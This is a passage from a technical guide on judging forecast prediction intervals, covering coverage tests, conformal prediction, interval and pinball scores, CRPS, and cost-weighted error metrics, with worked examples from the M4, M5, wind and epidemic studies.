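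Shocks that hit many products at once reduce the number of independent outcomes even more. A company with 100 products and 52 weeks has 5,200 outcomes, but a snowstorm can cause dozens of misses in one week. If misses across m products have an average correlation of ρ within a week, dividing the number of outcomes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives roughly the equivalent number of independent outcomes. With 100 products and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 5,200 outcomes are equivalent to about 480 independent ones.

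Clustered misses are also a fault in themselves when the forecasts are one step ahead, because the intervals should have widened after the first surprises. Suppose two forecasts issue 90% intervals for 52 weeks, and each misses five times. Forecast X's misses are scattered, while forecast Y's fall in five consecutive weeks. Kupiec's test gives both the same result because it only counts misses. In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that also uses their order. It estimates the miss rate separately for weeks that follow a hit and weeks that follow a miss, then tests whether the two rates differ.

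| | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks missed | 6, 17, 25, 38, 47 | 30 to 34 |
| Empirical coverage | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Kupiec statistic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Misses in weeks that follow a hit | 5 of 46 | 1 of 46 |
| Misses in weeks that follow a miss | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Christoffersen statistic for independence | 1.09 | 18.08 |

The critical value is 3.84, so the test rejects forecast Y but not X. Christoffersen also adds the two statistics to test the miss rate and independence together, with a critical value of 5.99. A retailer using Y could run short for five weeks in a row, long enough to use up its safety stock and lose regular customers.

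The test only compares each week with the one before it, so it can overlook misses that recur every December. It is also unsuitable for overlapping forecasts without adjustment, since even perfect intervals would have clustered misses. At a four-week horizon, keeping only every fourth forecast avoids this but leaves a much smaller sample.

### What an average hides

Suppose 80% of a company's outcomes come from steady products, whose 90% intervals cover 98% of actuals. The other 20% come from promoted products, whose 90% intervals cover only 58%. Total coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, which matches the target, but the intervals are too wide for the steady products and too narrow for the promoted ones. As a result, the company holds too much stock of the steady products and runs out of the promoted ones.

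A forecaster can also produce this result on purpose. *Error measures* describes someone who has to supply 80% intervals and sets enormous ones for four periods and a very narrow one for the fifth. The hit rate will be about 80%, but the intervals are useless. The book therefore recommends judging coverage only over a period in which the method for making the intervals stayed fixed. Even a fixed method can produce intervals that are too wide for some products and too narrow for others, for example if it gives every product the same width in units. Analysts can catch some of this by scoring width along with coverage, and more of it by calculating coverage separately for each segment, horizon and season.

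Coverage can vary widely by season. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tests 95% intervals for deaths in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Intervals from a negative binomial model, a standard choice for counts, covered 93% of outcomes over the whole year but 85% in December to February and 99% in September to November. One of the alternatives built from past forecast errors covered 91% over the year and 89% to 94% in each season. An analyst who saw only the annual figures would choose the negative binomial intervals, despite their poor winter coverage.

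Segments should be groups that the forecaster could identify when making the forecast, such as product type, predicted volume or month. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) instead groups simulated outcomes by their actual size, which is known only afterwards. It reports results for 90% intervals built by bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. These intervals covered 84% of outcomes overall, but coverage fell from 100% in the two quarters with the smallest outcomes to 95% in the third and 42% in the largest.

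Even perfect intervals would show some of this pattern, for the same reason that Tichy and colleagues avoid grouping by actual sales. If the 90% intervals were identical and demand were purely random, coverage would be 80% in the top and bottom quarters of actual sales and 100% in the middle two. This effect is too small to fully explain coverage of 42%.

Smaller groups also have larger margins of error. Thirteen weeks of one season give a margin of about ±16 points around 90% coverage. If the analyst tests 20 segments at the 5% level, about one will fail by chance even when every interval is right.

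### Why intervals are usually too narrow

*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) examined all 1,001 series from the 1982 contest. In the data used to fit the models, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to what theory predicted, but in the forecast period it was much higher for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

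Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the gap for the same series. He fitted an exponential smoothing model to each one and calculated the variance of its fitted errors at every horizon. He then built intervals in two ways. The first assumed normal errors, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the forecast. The second used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but requires 4.47 standard deviations on each side.

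| Periods ahead | Normal 95% intervals | Chebyshev 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 71.8% | 93.3% |
| 12 | 77.2% | 97.7% |
| 18 | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| All horizons | 78.2% | 96.4% |

The normal intervals missed about 22% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%. Coverage is lower six periods ahead than 12 periods ahead because the mix of series changes. Gardner forecast annual series for only six periods and quarterly series for eight, so only monthly series remain at later horizons. In a subset of 111 series, normal intervals covered 63% of outcomes for annual data and 80% for monthly data. For series with fewer than 20 observations for fitting, they covered 57%.

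Gardner concludes that normal intervals are dangerously misleading, and his results support that for intervals built from fitted errors. His alternative, Chebyshev intervals, is less convincing. They are more than twice as wide, and their coverage comes close to 95% because the extra width happens to offset the uncertainty that fitted errors leave out. At one period ahead, they are too wide and cover 98.6%. Gardner says there is no guarantee that the approach will do as well on other data.

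Later work found the same problem in other methods. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014), Rob Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals from a family of exponential smoothing models covered between 71% and 87% of outcomes in his tests. He attributes the shortfall to missing sources of uncertainty. Standard formulas usually account for little beyond the random error in each period. They treat the estimated parameters as exact, the chosen model as correct, and the past pattern as certain to continue.

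*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) simulates 10,000 series of 100 observations from one known type of model, fits models to the first 90 observations and forecasts the last 10. When the software was given the correct form of the model and only had to estimate its parameters, coverage was just below the stated 80% and 95%. When it also had to choose the form from the data, as it would in practice, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further at longer horizons. These conditions were unrealistically easy, since the data contained no outliers or changes of pattern.

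Changes in a series' pattern can hurt coverage more than any of these problems. One of Gardner's quarterly series changed direction after the forecast origin, and only three of its eight actual values fell inside the 95% intervals that assumed normal errors. Errors also tend to have fatter tails than the normal distribution. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, examined more than 2.6 million residuals from yearly and quarterly series. The normal distribution fitted well within two standard deviations but underestimated how often larger errors occur. This matters most for 95% or 99% intervals, whose ends lie in the tails.

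### Coverage in the M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 asked entrants for point forecasts and 95% intervals for 100,000 series. Of these series, 95% were yearly, quarterly or monthly, with horizons of 6, 8 and 18 periods respectively. The organizers ranked the intervals by a version of the interval score, which combines width with a penalty for values that fall outside the interval. They also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) lists these gaps for the top five methods.

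| Rank and method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smyl | 0.3 points | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2. Montero-Manso and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3. Doornik and colleagues | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 4. Exponential smoothing benchmark | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5. Fiorucci and Louzada | 16.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The gaps are absolute values, but coverage can't exceed 100%, so any gap above 5 points must be a shortfall. The benchmark's yearly intervals therefore covered about 84% of outcomes, while its monthly intervals were within 2 points of the target. Coverage was also weakest for yearly series in Gardner's data.

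The third entry's coverage was off by 4.4 points because Castle, Doornik and Hendry deliberately built 90% intervals. Against that target it was off by only 0.7 points, so the larger figure is not a sign of poor calibration. Readers need to know the forecaster's target level to interpret a coverage figure.

*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organizers' first summary, calls the interval results of the two most accurate methods an amazing success. The results are impressive next to Gardner's 78%, and they show that intervals need not be as narrow as those of standard methods. But they are averages over all series and horizons. Castle and colleagues note that their own coverage charts, which average in the same way, don't show coverage at any specific horizon.

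The team had set the width of its intervals by holding out part of the training data and checking how many outcomes fell inside. After the competition, it developed a new version, also tuned on held-out data, whose coverage came within 0.5 percentage points of 95%. A business can do this without a sophisticated model by setting the width from its forecast errors on held-out data at the relevant horizon.

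### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction turns this remedy into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee, and it works with any forecasting model. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Fit the model on part of the data and forecast the rest, called the calibration set.
2. Sort the absolute errors on the calibration set from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval with 99 calibration errors, take the 90th smallest, and add it to and subtract it from each new forecast.

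The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, the 99 old ones and itself. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the actual value falls inside the interval. The guarantee doesn't require normal errors or a correct model.

*pintervals* (2026), which introduces a software package for such intervals, confirms this in simulations that split the data at random into calibration and test sets, making the errors exchangeable. On average, conformal 90% intervals covered 89.9% of outcomes, intervals that assumed normal errors covered 90.7%, and bootstrapped intervals covered 89.8%. The conformal method therefore had no real advantage on well-behaved data.

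The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. Intervals that cover 98% of steady products and 58% of promoted ones satisfy it. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration errors, the true coverage of the intervals has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so one company's intervals could easily cover 86% or 94%. Calibrating separately gives each segment its own guarantee but needs enough past errors in every segment. In the armed conflict simulation, a version calibrated separately for four ranges of outcomes covered between 90% and 95% in every quarter of the data.

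Exchangeability is the harder problem for business forecasts because sales have trends, seasons and sudden shifts. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on a sliding window of recent errors, which lets the intervals adjust to gradual change. The method aims for approximate, not guaranteed, coverage.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the intervals after every outcome. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the step size is 0.05. After a miss, the method lowers the miss rate used to set the next interval by 0.05 × 0.9, from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the interval. After a hit, it raises the rate by 0.05 × 0.1, from 10% to 10.5%, which narrows the interval slightly. Nine hits offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%, even if the data are not exchangeable.

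This promise applies only to the long run. With these settings, the proven bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates is 0.95 / (0.05 × n) after n forecasts. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts but 37 after 52, which is too loose to be useful for a year of weekly data. The method can also reach the right average by missing several times in a row and then issuing intervals that are too wide.

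El Halabi and Brandt study what happens when outcomes arrive late. With a four-week horizon, the forecaster must wait four weeks to learn whether today's interval contained the outcome. They show that the procedure then behaves like four separate sequences, each updated once every four weeks, and they derive a bound on long-run coverage that depends on the delay. In a year of weekly data, each sequence gets only 13 updates. Their simulations suggest that the harm from a delay depends on its length relative to how long past errors remain informative. This is clearest when errors persist from one period to the next. A four-week delay matters little if a shift in demand lasts for months, but if the shift lasts two weeks, the intervals widen after it has passed.

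## Judging intervals by width as well as coverage

A forecaster can reach the right coverage without knowing anything about the coming week. If weekly sales fell between 500 and 1,500 units in 90% of past weeks, and nothing about the product changes, that range will also contain sales in about 90% of future weeks. But the range is no use to a planner who already knows that next week will be quiet. An analyst therefore also has to measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of actual sales.

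Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a narrow interval that misses too often misleads its user. Among calibrated forecasts, the sharper one is better because it leaves a narrower range of outcomes to prepare for.

### Four forecasters with nearly the same coverage

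To show why coverage isn't enough, Gneiting and colleagues tested four invented forecasters on 10,000 simulated cases. In each case, they drew a level from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centered on that level, also with a standard deviation of 1. The level represents everything an expert could know in advance, such as whether next week will be quiet.

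The ideal forecaster knows the level and issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores the level and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, much like the fixed range from 500 to 1,500. The unfocused forecaster knows the level but blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down. Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher who devised it, assigns each case at random to one of three students. One student forecasts half a unit too high, another forecasts half a unit too low, and the third has the right center but too much spread.

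| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and sharpness in one number, and lower is better. It ranks the four forecasters in the same order as interval width does, while their coverage is nearly the same. The climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones. More data wouldn't help much in telling the forecasters apart by coverage, because the climatological and unfocused forecasters have exactly the right coverage in theory, and Hamill's 50% and 90% intervals are each off by only about 0.6 percentage points.

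Measuring coverage by segment would expose the climatological forecaster's weakness. Its 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to +2.33, so it covers 98% of outcomes when the level is 0 but only 63% when the level is 2. To run that check, however, an analyst has to guess what the forecaster ignored and choose segments that reflect it, whereas comparing widths requires no such guess.

### A wind farm where the best method had the worst coverage

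Gneiting and colleagues then compared three methods on 5,136 real forecasts of average wind speed, made two hours ahead for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The persistence method takes the latest wind speed and adds the spread of its 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a daily pattern and the site's recent history. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two weather towers elsewhere in the region.

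| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching method had the best overall score and beat the autoregressive method in each of the seven months, which would happen with a probability of 1 in 128 if the two were equally good. But an analyst who ranked the methods by how close their 90% intervals came to 90% coverage would put the autoregressive method first and the regime-switching method last.

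The regime-switching intervals are narrower mostly because of better information rather than overconfidence. If errors are roughly normal, widening them by about 5% would raise their coverage from 88.4% to 90%. They would then average about 5.6 m/s wide, still 15% narrower than the autoregressive intervals. The autoregressive method's 90.4% coverage also makes it look better calibrated than it is, because its 50% intervals covered 55.6% of outcomes.

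### The interval score

The interval score puts width and misses in one number. For an interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is:

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the actual to the nearest end, if the actual fell outside)

The term U − L is the interval's width, which always counts toward the score. The other term is a penalty that applies only when the actual value falls outside the interval, and it grows with the size of the miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of a miss adds 20 to the score. The multiplier is 10 for 80% intervals and 40 for 95% intervals, because a miss is more serious when the stated coverage is higher. The score goes back to work by I. R. Dunsmore in 1968 and Robert Winkler in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score.

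Suppose three methods each issue 90% intervals for the same 20 weeks.

| Method | Width | Misses | Coverage | Average penalty per week | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 | None | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 24 | 2, by 3 units each | 90% | 2 × 3 × 20 / 20 = 6 | 30 |
| Narrow | 16 | 5, by 4 units each | 75% | 5 × 4 × 20 / 20 = 20 | 36 |

Medium has the best score, and a coverage check would also favor it. More surprisingly, Narrow scores better than Wide, although it missed five weeks instead of the intended two. Its misses were small, and its intervals were 24 units narrower than Wide's every week. If it had missed by 5 units each time, it would have scored 41 and come last, even though its coverage would have been the same.

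### Why honest quantiles get the best score

A forecaster gets the best expected interval score by stating the quantiles they believe in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit, the width goes up by 1 every week, and the penalty falls by 20 in weeks when the actual lies above the interval. The change lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a week is above 1 in 20, so the best upper end has exactly 5% of the probability above it. By the same reasoning, the best lower end has 5% below it, and the best interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

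The interval score penalizes forecasters who reach 80% coverage by issuing four very wide intervals and then a very narrow one. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 100 units. Intervals set to cover the middle 80% of that distribution have an expected score of 351. A forecaster who issues intervals 1,000 units wide in four periods out of five, and a single number in the fifth, also has 80% coverage but a worse expected score of about 960.

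The narrowest intervals with the right average coverage aren't always the most useful, and a proper score also guards against this subtler problem. Suppose a product's forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 units in ordinary weeks and 40 in promotion weeks, and each kind makes up half of the weeks. A forecaster can reduce average width without changing average coverage by covering too much in ordinary weeks, where extra coverage adds little width, and too little in promotion weeks.

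| Intervals | Ordinary weeks (coverage) | Promotion weeks (coverage) | Overall coverage | Average width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% intervals | ±16.4 (90%) | ±65.8 (90%) | 90% | 82 | 103 |
| Narrowest with 90% overall | ±21.6 (97%) | ±55.0 (83%) | 90% | 77 | 109 |

The second set of intervals looks better on overall coverage and average width, but it would leave the company short more often during promotions. The interval score ranks the first set higher. Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their principle, constructing cases in which forecasts that are calibrated on average are sharper than the true distributions. "Subject to calibration" therefore has to mean more than the right average coverage.

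### Pinball loss for a single quantile

A stock planner often needs only one quantile, and the pinball loss scores it. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (for example, 0.85), the loss is:

- τ × (actual − q) if the actual is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − actual) if the actual is at or below q

The planner who ordered 3,260 units used the 85% quantile. If demand is 3,360, the pinball loss is 0.85 × 100 = 85. If demand is 3,160, it is 0.15 × 100 = 15. Being 100 units short therefore counts almost six times as much as being 100 over, and the expected loss is lowest when demand has an 85% chance of being at or below the forecast. AWS's *Evaluating Predictor Accuracy*, the documentation for a forecasting service now closed to new customers, recommends the 75% quantile for retailers who lose more from running out than from overstocking. At the 50% quantile, the pinball loss is half the absolute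 error.

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by 2/α. In week 3, Model 1's 80% interval for product A ran from 920 to 1,080 units and the actual was 900. The lower end is the 10% quantile, so its loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The upper end is the 90% quantile, so its loss is 0.1 × 180 = 18. Multiplying the sum of 36 by 2/0.2 = 10 gives 360, which equals the width of 160 plus the penalty of 10 × 20.

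### From several quantiles to the whole distribution

Averaging pinball losses over many quantiles gives a score for the whole forecast distribution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations from many teams. Each team reported a median and 11 intervals, or 23 quantiles. The weighted interval score is the average of the doubled pinball losses over these quantiles.

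With enough evenly spaced quantiles, this average approaches the CRPS. The CRPS itself is calculated from the forecast's cumulative probability, the chance it gives to outcomes at or below each value. An analyst compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual value, squares the gap at every value and adds up the squares. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from a US flu forecasting challenge, the weighted interval score and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

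Many forecasting systems produce a set of equally likely scenarios, and for these the CRPS has a simpler form:

CRPS = average distance from the scenarios to the actual − half the average distance between two scenarios drawn at random

Suppose the scenarios for product C are sales of 1, 2 or 3 units every week. If the actual is 4, the average distance to it is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2. Two scenarios drawn at random, with repeats allowed, are 0.89 apart on average. The CRPS subtracts half of that, giving 2 − 0.44 = 1.56, while a point forecast of 2 would have an absolute error of 2. If the actual is 2, the CRPS is 0.22 and the point forecast's error is 0. Over the four test weeks, the CRPS averages 1.06, compared with an MAE of 1.5 for the point forecast.

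For a point forecast, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the absolute error and is in the same units. An analyst can therefore use it to compare a point forecast fairly with a distribution and see how much the extra information helped.

The logarithmic score is also proper, like the CRPS, but it uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred and ignores how close the rest of the forecast was. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as hospital beds needed on a certain day, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the count turns out to be 190, the logarithmic score favors the lower forecast, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favors the higher forecast by 87.8 to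 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A planner who had prepared for the higher forecast would have been short by fewer beds, so a score that measures distance suits most business uses better.

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, compared models on 101 real datasets and also found that the ranking depends on the scoring rule. They conclude that no rule is best for every purpose and that whoever requests a distribution should name the rule in advance. Their datasets are tables of unrelated cases rather than time series, but Gneiting gives similar advice for point forecasts.

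### Comparing products of different size

Interval scores are in the units of the data, so analysts need to scale them before averaging across products. The M4 competition used the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), which divides a series' average interval score by the historical MAE of the naive forecast, as MASE does for point forecasts. Under the formula in R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017), each unit by which an actual value fell outside the competition's 95% interval added 40 to that period's score before scaling.

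The table applies it to Model 1's 80% intervals, with the same historical scales as for MASE.

| Product | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score | Naive historical MAE | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 160 | 210 | 100 | 2.10 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Mean | 10 of 12 | 71 | 88.5 | | 2.28 |

Product A contributes 79% of the unscaled total. After scaling, product C has the worst score, because its single miss of one unit was large for a product that sells two units a week. MSIS has the same weakness as MASE when a product's history is almost constant.

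The M5 competition used 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). For each series, entrants forecast the median and the ends of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals, nine quantiles in all. The organizers calculated the pinball loss for each quantile and divided it by the average day-to-day change in the series' history to get the scaled pinball loss.

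AWS's weighted quantile loss instead divides the doubled pinball losses by total actual sales, so at the median it equals WAPE. Managers who already use WAPE may find this version the easiest to read, although high-volume products dominate it too.

Whatever the scale, analysts should use the mean to combine proper scores, because the mean of proper scores is itself proper. A median would ignore the rare large misses that intervals are meant to warn about. Averaging each horizon separately also helps, since Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for distant horizons vary more and can dominate the total.

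### Objections to a single score

An interval score is harder to explain than coverage. A manager understands that 90% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, but a score of 210 means little without a comparison. Bracher and colleagues make the score easier to interpret by splitting it into three stacked bars: the width, the penalty for forecasting too high and the penalty for forecasting too low. In their comparison of two flu models, SARIMA and KCDE, the intervals had similar widths. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, while KCDE's covered all of them. SARIMA had the better coverage but the worse weighted interval score, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25, and the bars show that the difference came from its larger penalties for misses.

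Another complaint is that the score depends on the units of each series. The usual answer is to scale it, but that isn't always necessary. Bracher and colleagues defend letting large series dominate, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The same reasoning applies when a company scores its forecasts in dollars and cares about the total, but not when it forecasts demand for cheap spare parts that can stop a production line.

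The interval score's penalty for a miss depends on the promised coverage. At 90%, each unit by which the actual value falls outside the interval counts 20 times as much as a unit of width. The most important practical objection to the score is that this ratio may not match a firm's own costs, but the firm can change the ratio by choosing a different coverage. If a unit of miss costs it 50 times as much as a unit of width, it should ask for 96% intervals, because 2/0.04 is 50. If shortages cost more than surpluses, it can choose a separate quantile for each end and score each with its own pinball loss.

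*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the known formula for proper interval scores leaves little freedom in design, which is a drawback for people who train forecasters. Even when the actual value falls inside the interval, the loss has to rise with the upper end according to a fixed function. That function doesn't have to be linear, though. For example, computing the score on the logarithms of sales keeps it proper and measures width and misses as ratios.

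### A modified Winkler score

Schweizer and colleagues respond to the fixed ratio by making misses cost more when coverage is too low. Their modified mean Winkler score works in three steps:

1. Set a minimum acceptable coverage, which is the nominal level minus an allowance for chance of 1.645 × √(α(1 − α)/n). For 90% intervals over 20 weeks, the minimum is 79%.
2. If coverage falls below the minimum, divide the shortfall by the share of misses. Narrow covered 75% of weeks, so the result is 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16.
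3. Multiply all the miss penalties by e raised to twice that number, here 1.37, and add the width as usual.

Narrow's score rises from 36 to 43.5, which puts it behind Wide at 40. The scores for Medium and Wide don't change, because coverage above the minimum adds no extra penalty. This scoring suits users who would rather have intervals that are too wide than too narrow.

The modified score is no longer proper. The multiplier can only raise the penalties, so a forecaster who sees some risk of falling below the minimum coverage does better by stating wider intervals than they believe in. The score can also change sharply in small samples. If one of Narrow's five misses had been a hit, its coverage would have been 80%, the multiplier would not have applied, and its score would have been 32 instead of 43.5. The factor of two in the exponent is also a judgment, chosen to put enough weight on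 under-coverage. A firm that finds misses more expensive than the standard score assumes can raise the nominal coverage instead and keep a proper score.

### Why coverage and width belong beside the score

The interval score changes little when intervals are moderately too narrow or too wide, so a good score doesn't prove that they are calibrated. Suppose errors are normally distributed and a forecaster makes 80% intervals 20% too narrow. Coverage drops to 69%, but the expected score is only about 4% worse. If the intervals are 20% too wide, coverage rises to 88% and the score is about 3% worse. A model with slightly smaller errors and badly calibrated intervals can therefore get the better score. An analyst who notices the problem can often correct the width using held-out data, so that model may still be the right choice.

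In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) compared models over 133 weeks of forecasts. One week ahead at the national level, the standard time-series model ARIMA had the best weighted interval score, 0.35, but its 95% intervals covered at most 86% of outcomes. An average of three epidemic models scored 0.38, and its 95% intervals covered 91%, the highest share of any model. A user who compared only the scores would have chosen ARIMA without learning that its intervals missed at least 14% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%.

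Width is worth reporting because people can judge it directly. A planner can tell whether a range of 160 units is narrow enough to act on, which is why *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) reports average width beside the score. When widths vary from week to week, the average isn't enough, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths. Some conformal methods occasionally issue infinitely wide intervals, which *Beyond Conformal Predictors* leaves out of the average score and reports separately as a share of all intervals. Readers need that share to see whether a method improved its score by issuing infinite intervals for the hardest cases.

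Analysts should also state which version of a score they used. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treats higher scores as better, but most recent work treats lower ones as better. Some authors also double the pinball loss, so two reports can give scores that differ by a factor of two for the same forecasts.

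## Weighting errors when segments matter unequally

An overall accuracy score for several products always weights them in some way, even if nobody chose the weights. Pooled RMSE gives the most weight to products with the largest errors, pooled WAPE to those with the highest sales, and MAPE to those with the lowest sales. Average MASE weights every product equally.

The table shows how much each product in the three-product dataset contributes to Model 1's score.

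| Metric | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE (share of squared error) | 94.5% | 5.4% | 0.05% |
| Pooled WAPE (share of absolute error) | 79% | 19% | 1.9% |
| Average MASE | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| MAPE, zero week dropped | 9% | 23% | 68% |

Each metric also determines how much an error on one product counts relative to an error on another. Under WAPE, a one-unit error on product C, the spare part, counts the same as a one-unit error on product A. Under average MASE, it counts as much as a 50-unit error on A, because the naive forecast's historical error was 100 units for A and 2 for C. Under MAPE, it counts as much as an error of roughly 250 to 1,000 units on A, depending on how many spare parts customers bought that week. A company that reports any of these metrics accepts its weighting, usually without discussing it.

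### Putting a price on each error

Suppose the company knows what its errors cost, in dollars per unit:

| Product | Cost per unit over | Cost per unit under |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 400 |

If the company stocks exactly what a model forecasts, leftover stock has no later value, and customers don't wait for missing items, we can calculate how much money that model's errors cost.

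| Product | Model 1: units over / under | Model 1: cost | Model 2: units over / under | Model 2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 / 100 | 350 | 70 / 40 | 150 |
| B | 30 / 30 | 180 | 30 / 30 | 180 |
| C | 3 / 3 | 1,350 | 0 / 8 | 3,200 |
| Total | | 1,880 | | 3,530 |

Product C accounts for 72% of Model 1's cost but only 1.9% of its absolute error. Model 2 costs almost twice as much as Model 1, yet scores better on three of the five accuracy metrics below.

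| Metric | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | 39.3 | 19.8 | 2 |
| Pooled WAPE | 7.2% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Average MASE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Average RMSSE | 0.61 | 0.66 | 1 |
| MAPE, zero week dropped | 24.6% | 33.9% | 1 |
| Cost | 1,880 | 3,530 | 1 |

Model 2 has the lower RMSE because of product A. Model 1's 100-unit miss in week 3 makes up 54% of its total squared error but costs only $100. A shortage of two spare parts in week 2 adds almost nothing to the squared error but costs $800.

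WAPE weights every unit of error equally. Model 2 has 140 fewer units of error on product A and two more on product C, so it looks much better by WAPE. But it saves $200 on A and loses $1,850 on C.

Average MASE comes closer, but it ignores the direction of the errors. It weights an error of one spare part 50 times as heavily as an error of one unit of A, which matches the relative cost of leftover stock. But being short one spare part costs 200 times as much as being short one unit of A, and all eight of Model 2's missed spare parts were shortages.

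MAPE and average RMSSE identify the cheaper model here only because their weights happen to suit this case. If product C were a washer, with each unit of over-forecast costing 1 dollar and each unit of under-forecast costing 2 dollars, Model 1's errors would cost 539 dollars and Model 2's only 346, but Model 1 would still score better on both metrics.

If unsold units can be sold the following week, a surplus in one week can cover a shortage in the next, so the cost of forecast errors depends on their order. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) proposes a metric for this case. It treats forecasts as deliveries into an imaginary warehouse and demand as withdrawals, and adds a cost for every unit in stock and every unfilled order in each period.

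In their example, one model forecasts an order of 8 units one period too early, and a second forecasts only 4 of the 8 units, also one period early. The first has the worse RMSE, 3.02 against 2.39, but a much lower cost, 0.14 against 2.00, because its 8 units are only stored for one period, while the second model leaves customers waiting. These costs assume that being one unit short costs three times as much per period as storing one. Recalculating the example with other prices shows that the second model would be cheaper only if storing a unit cost more than nine times as much as being one short.

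### The forecast that costs least

If over- and under-forecasts have different costs, the cheapest number to plan for is usually neither the mean nor the median. Ordering one more unit wastes the over-cost if nobody buys it and saves the under-cost if somebody does. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it times the under-cost exceeds the chance of not selling it times the over-cost. The two sides balance at this quantile of demand:

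cost-minimizing quantile = under-cost / (under-cost + over-cost)

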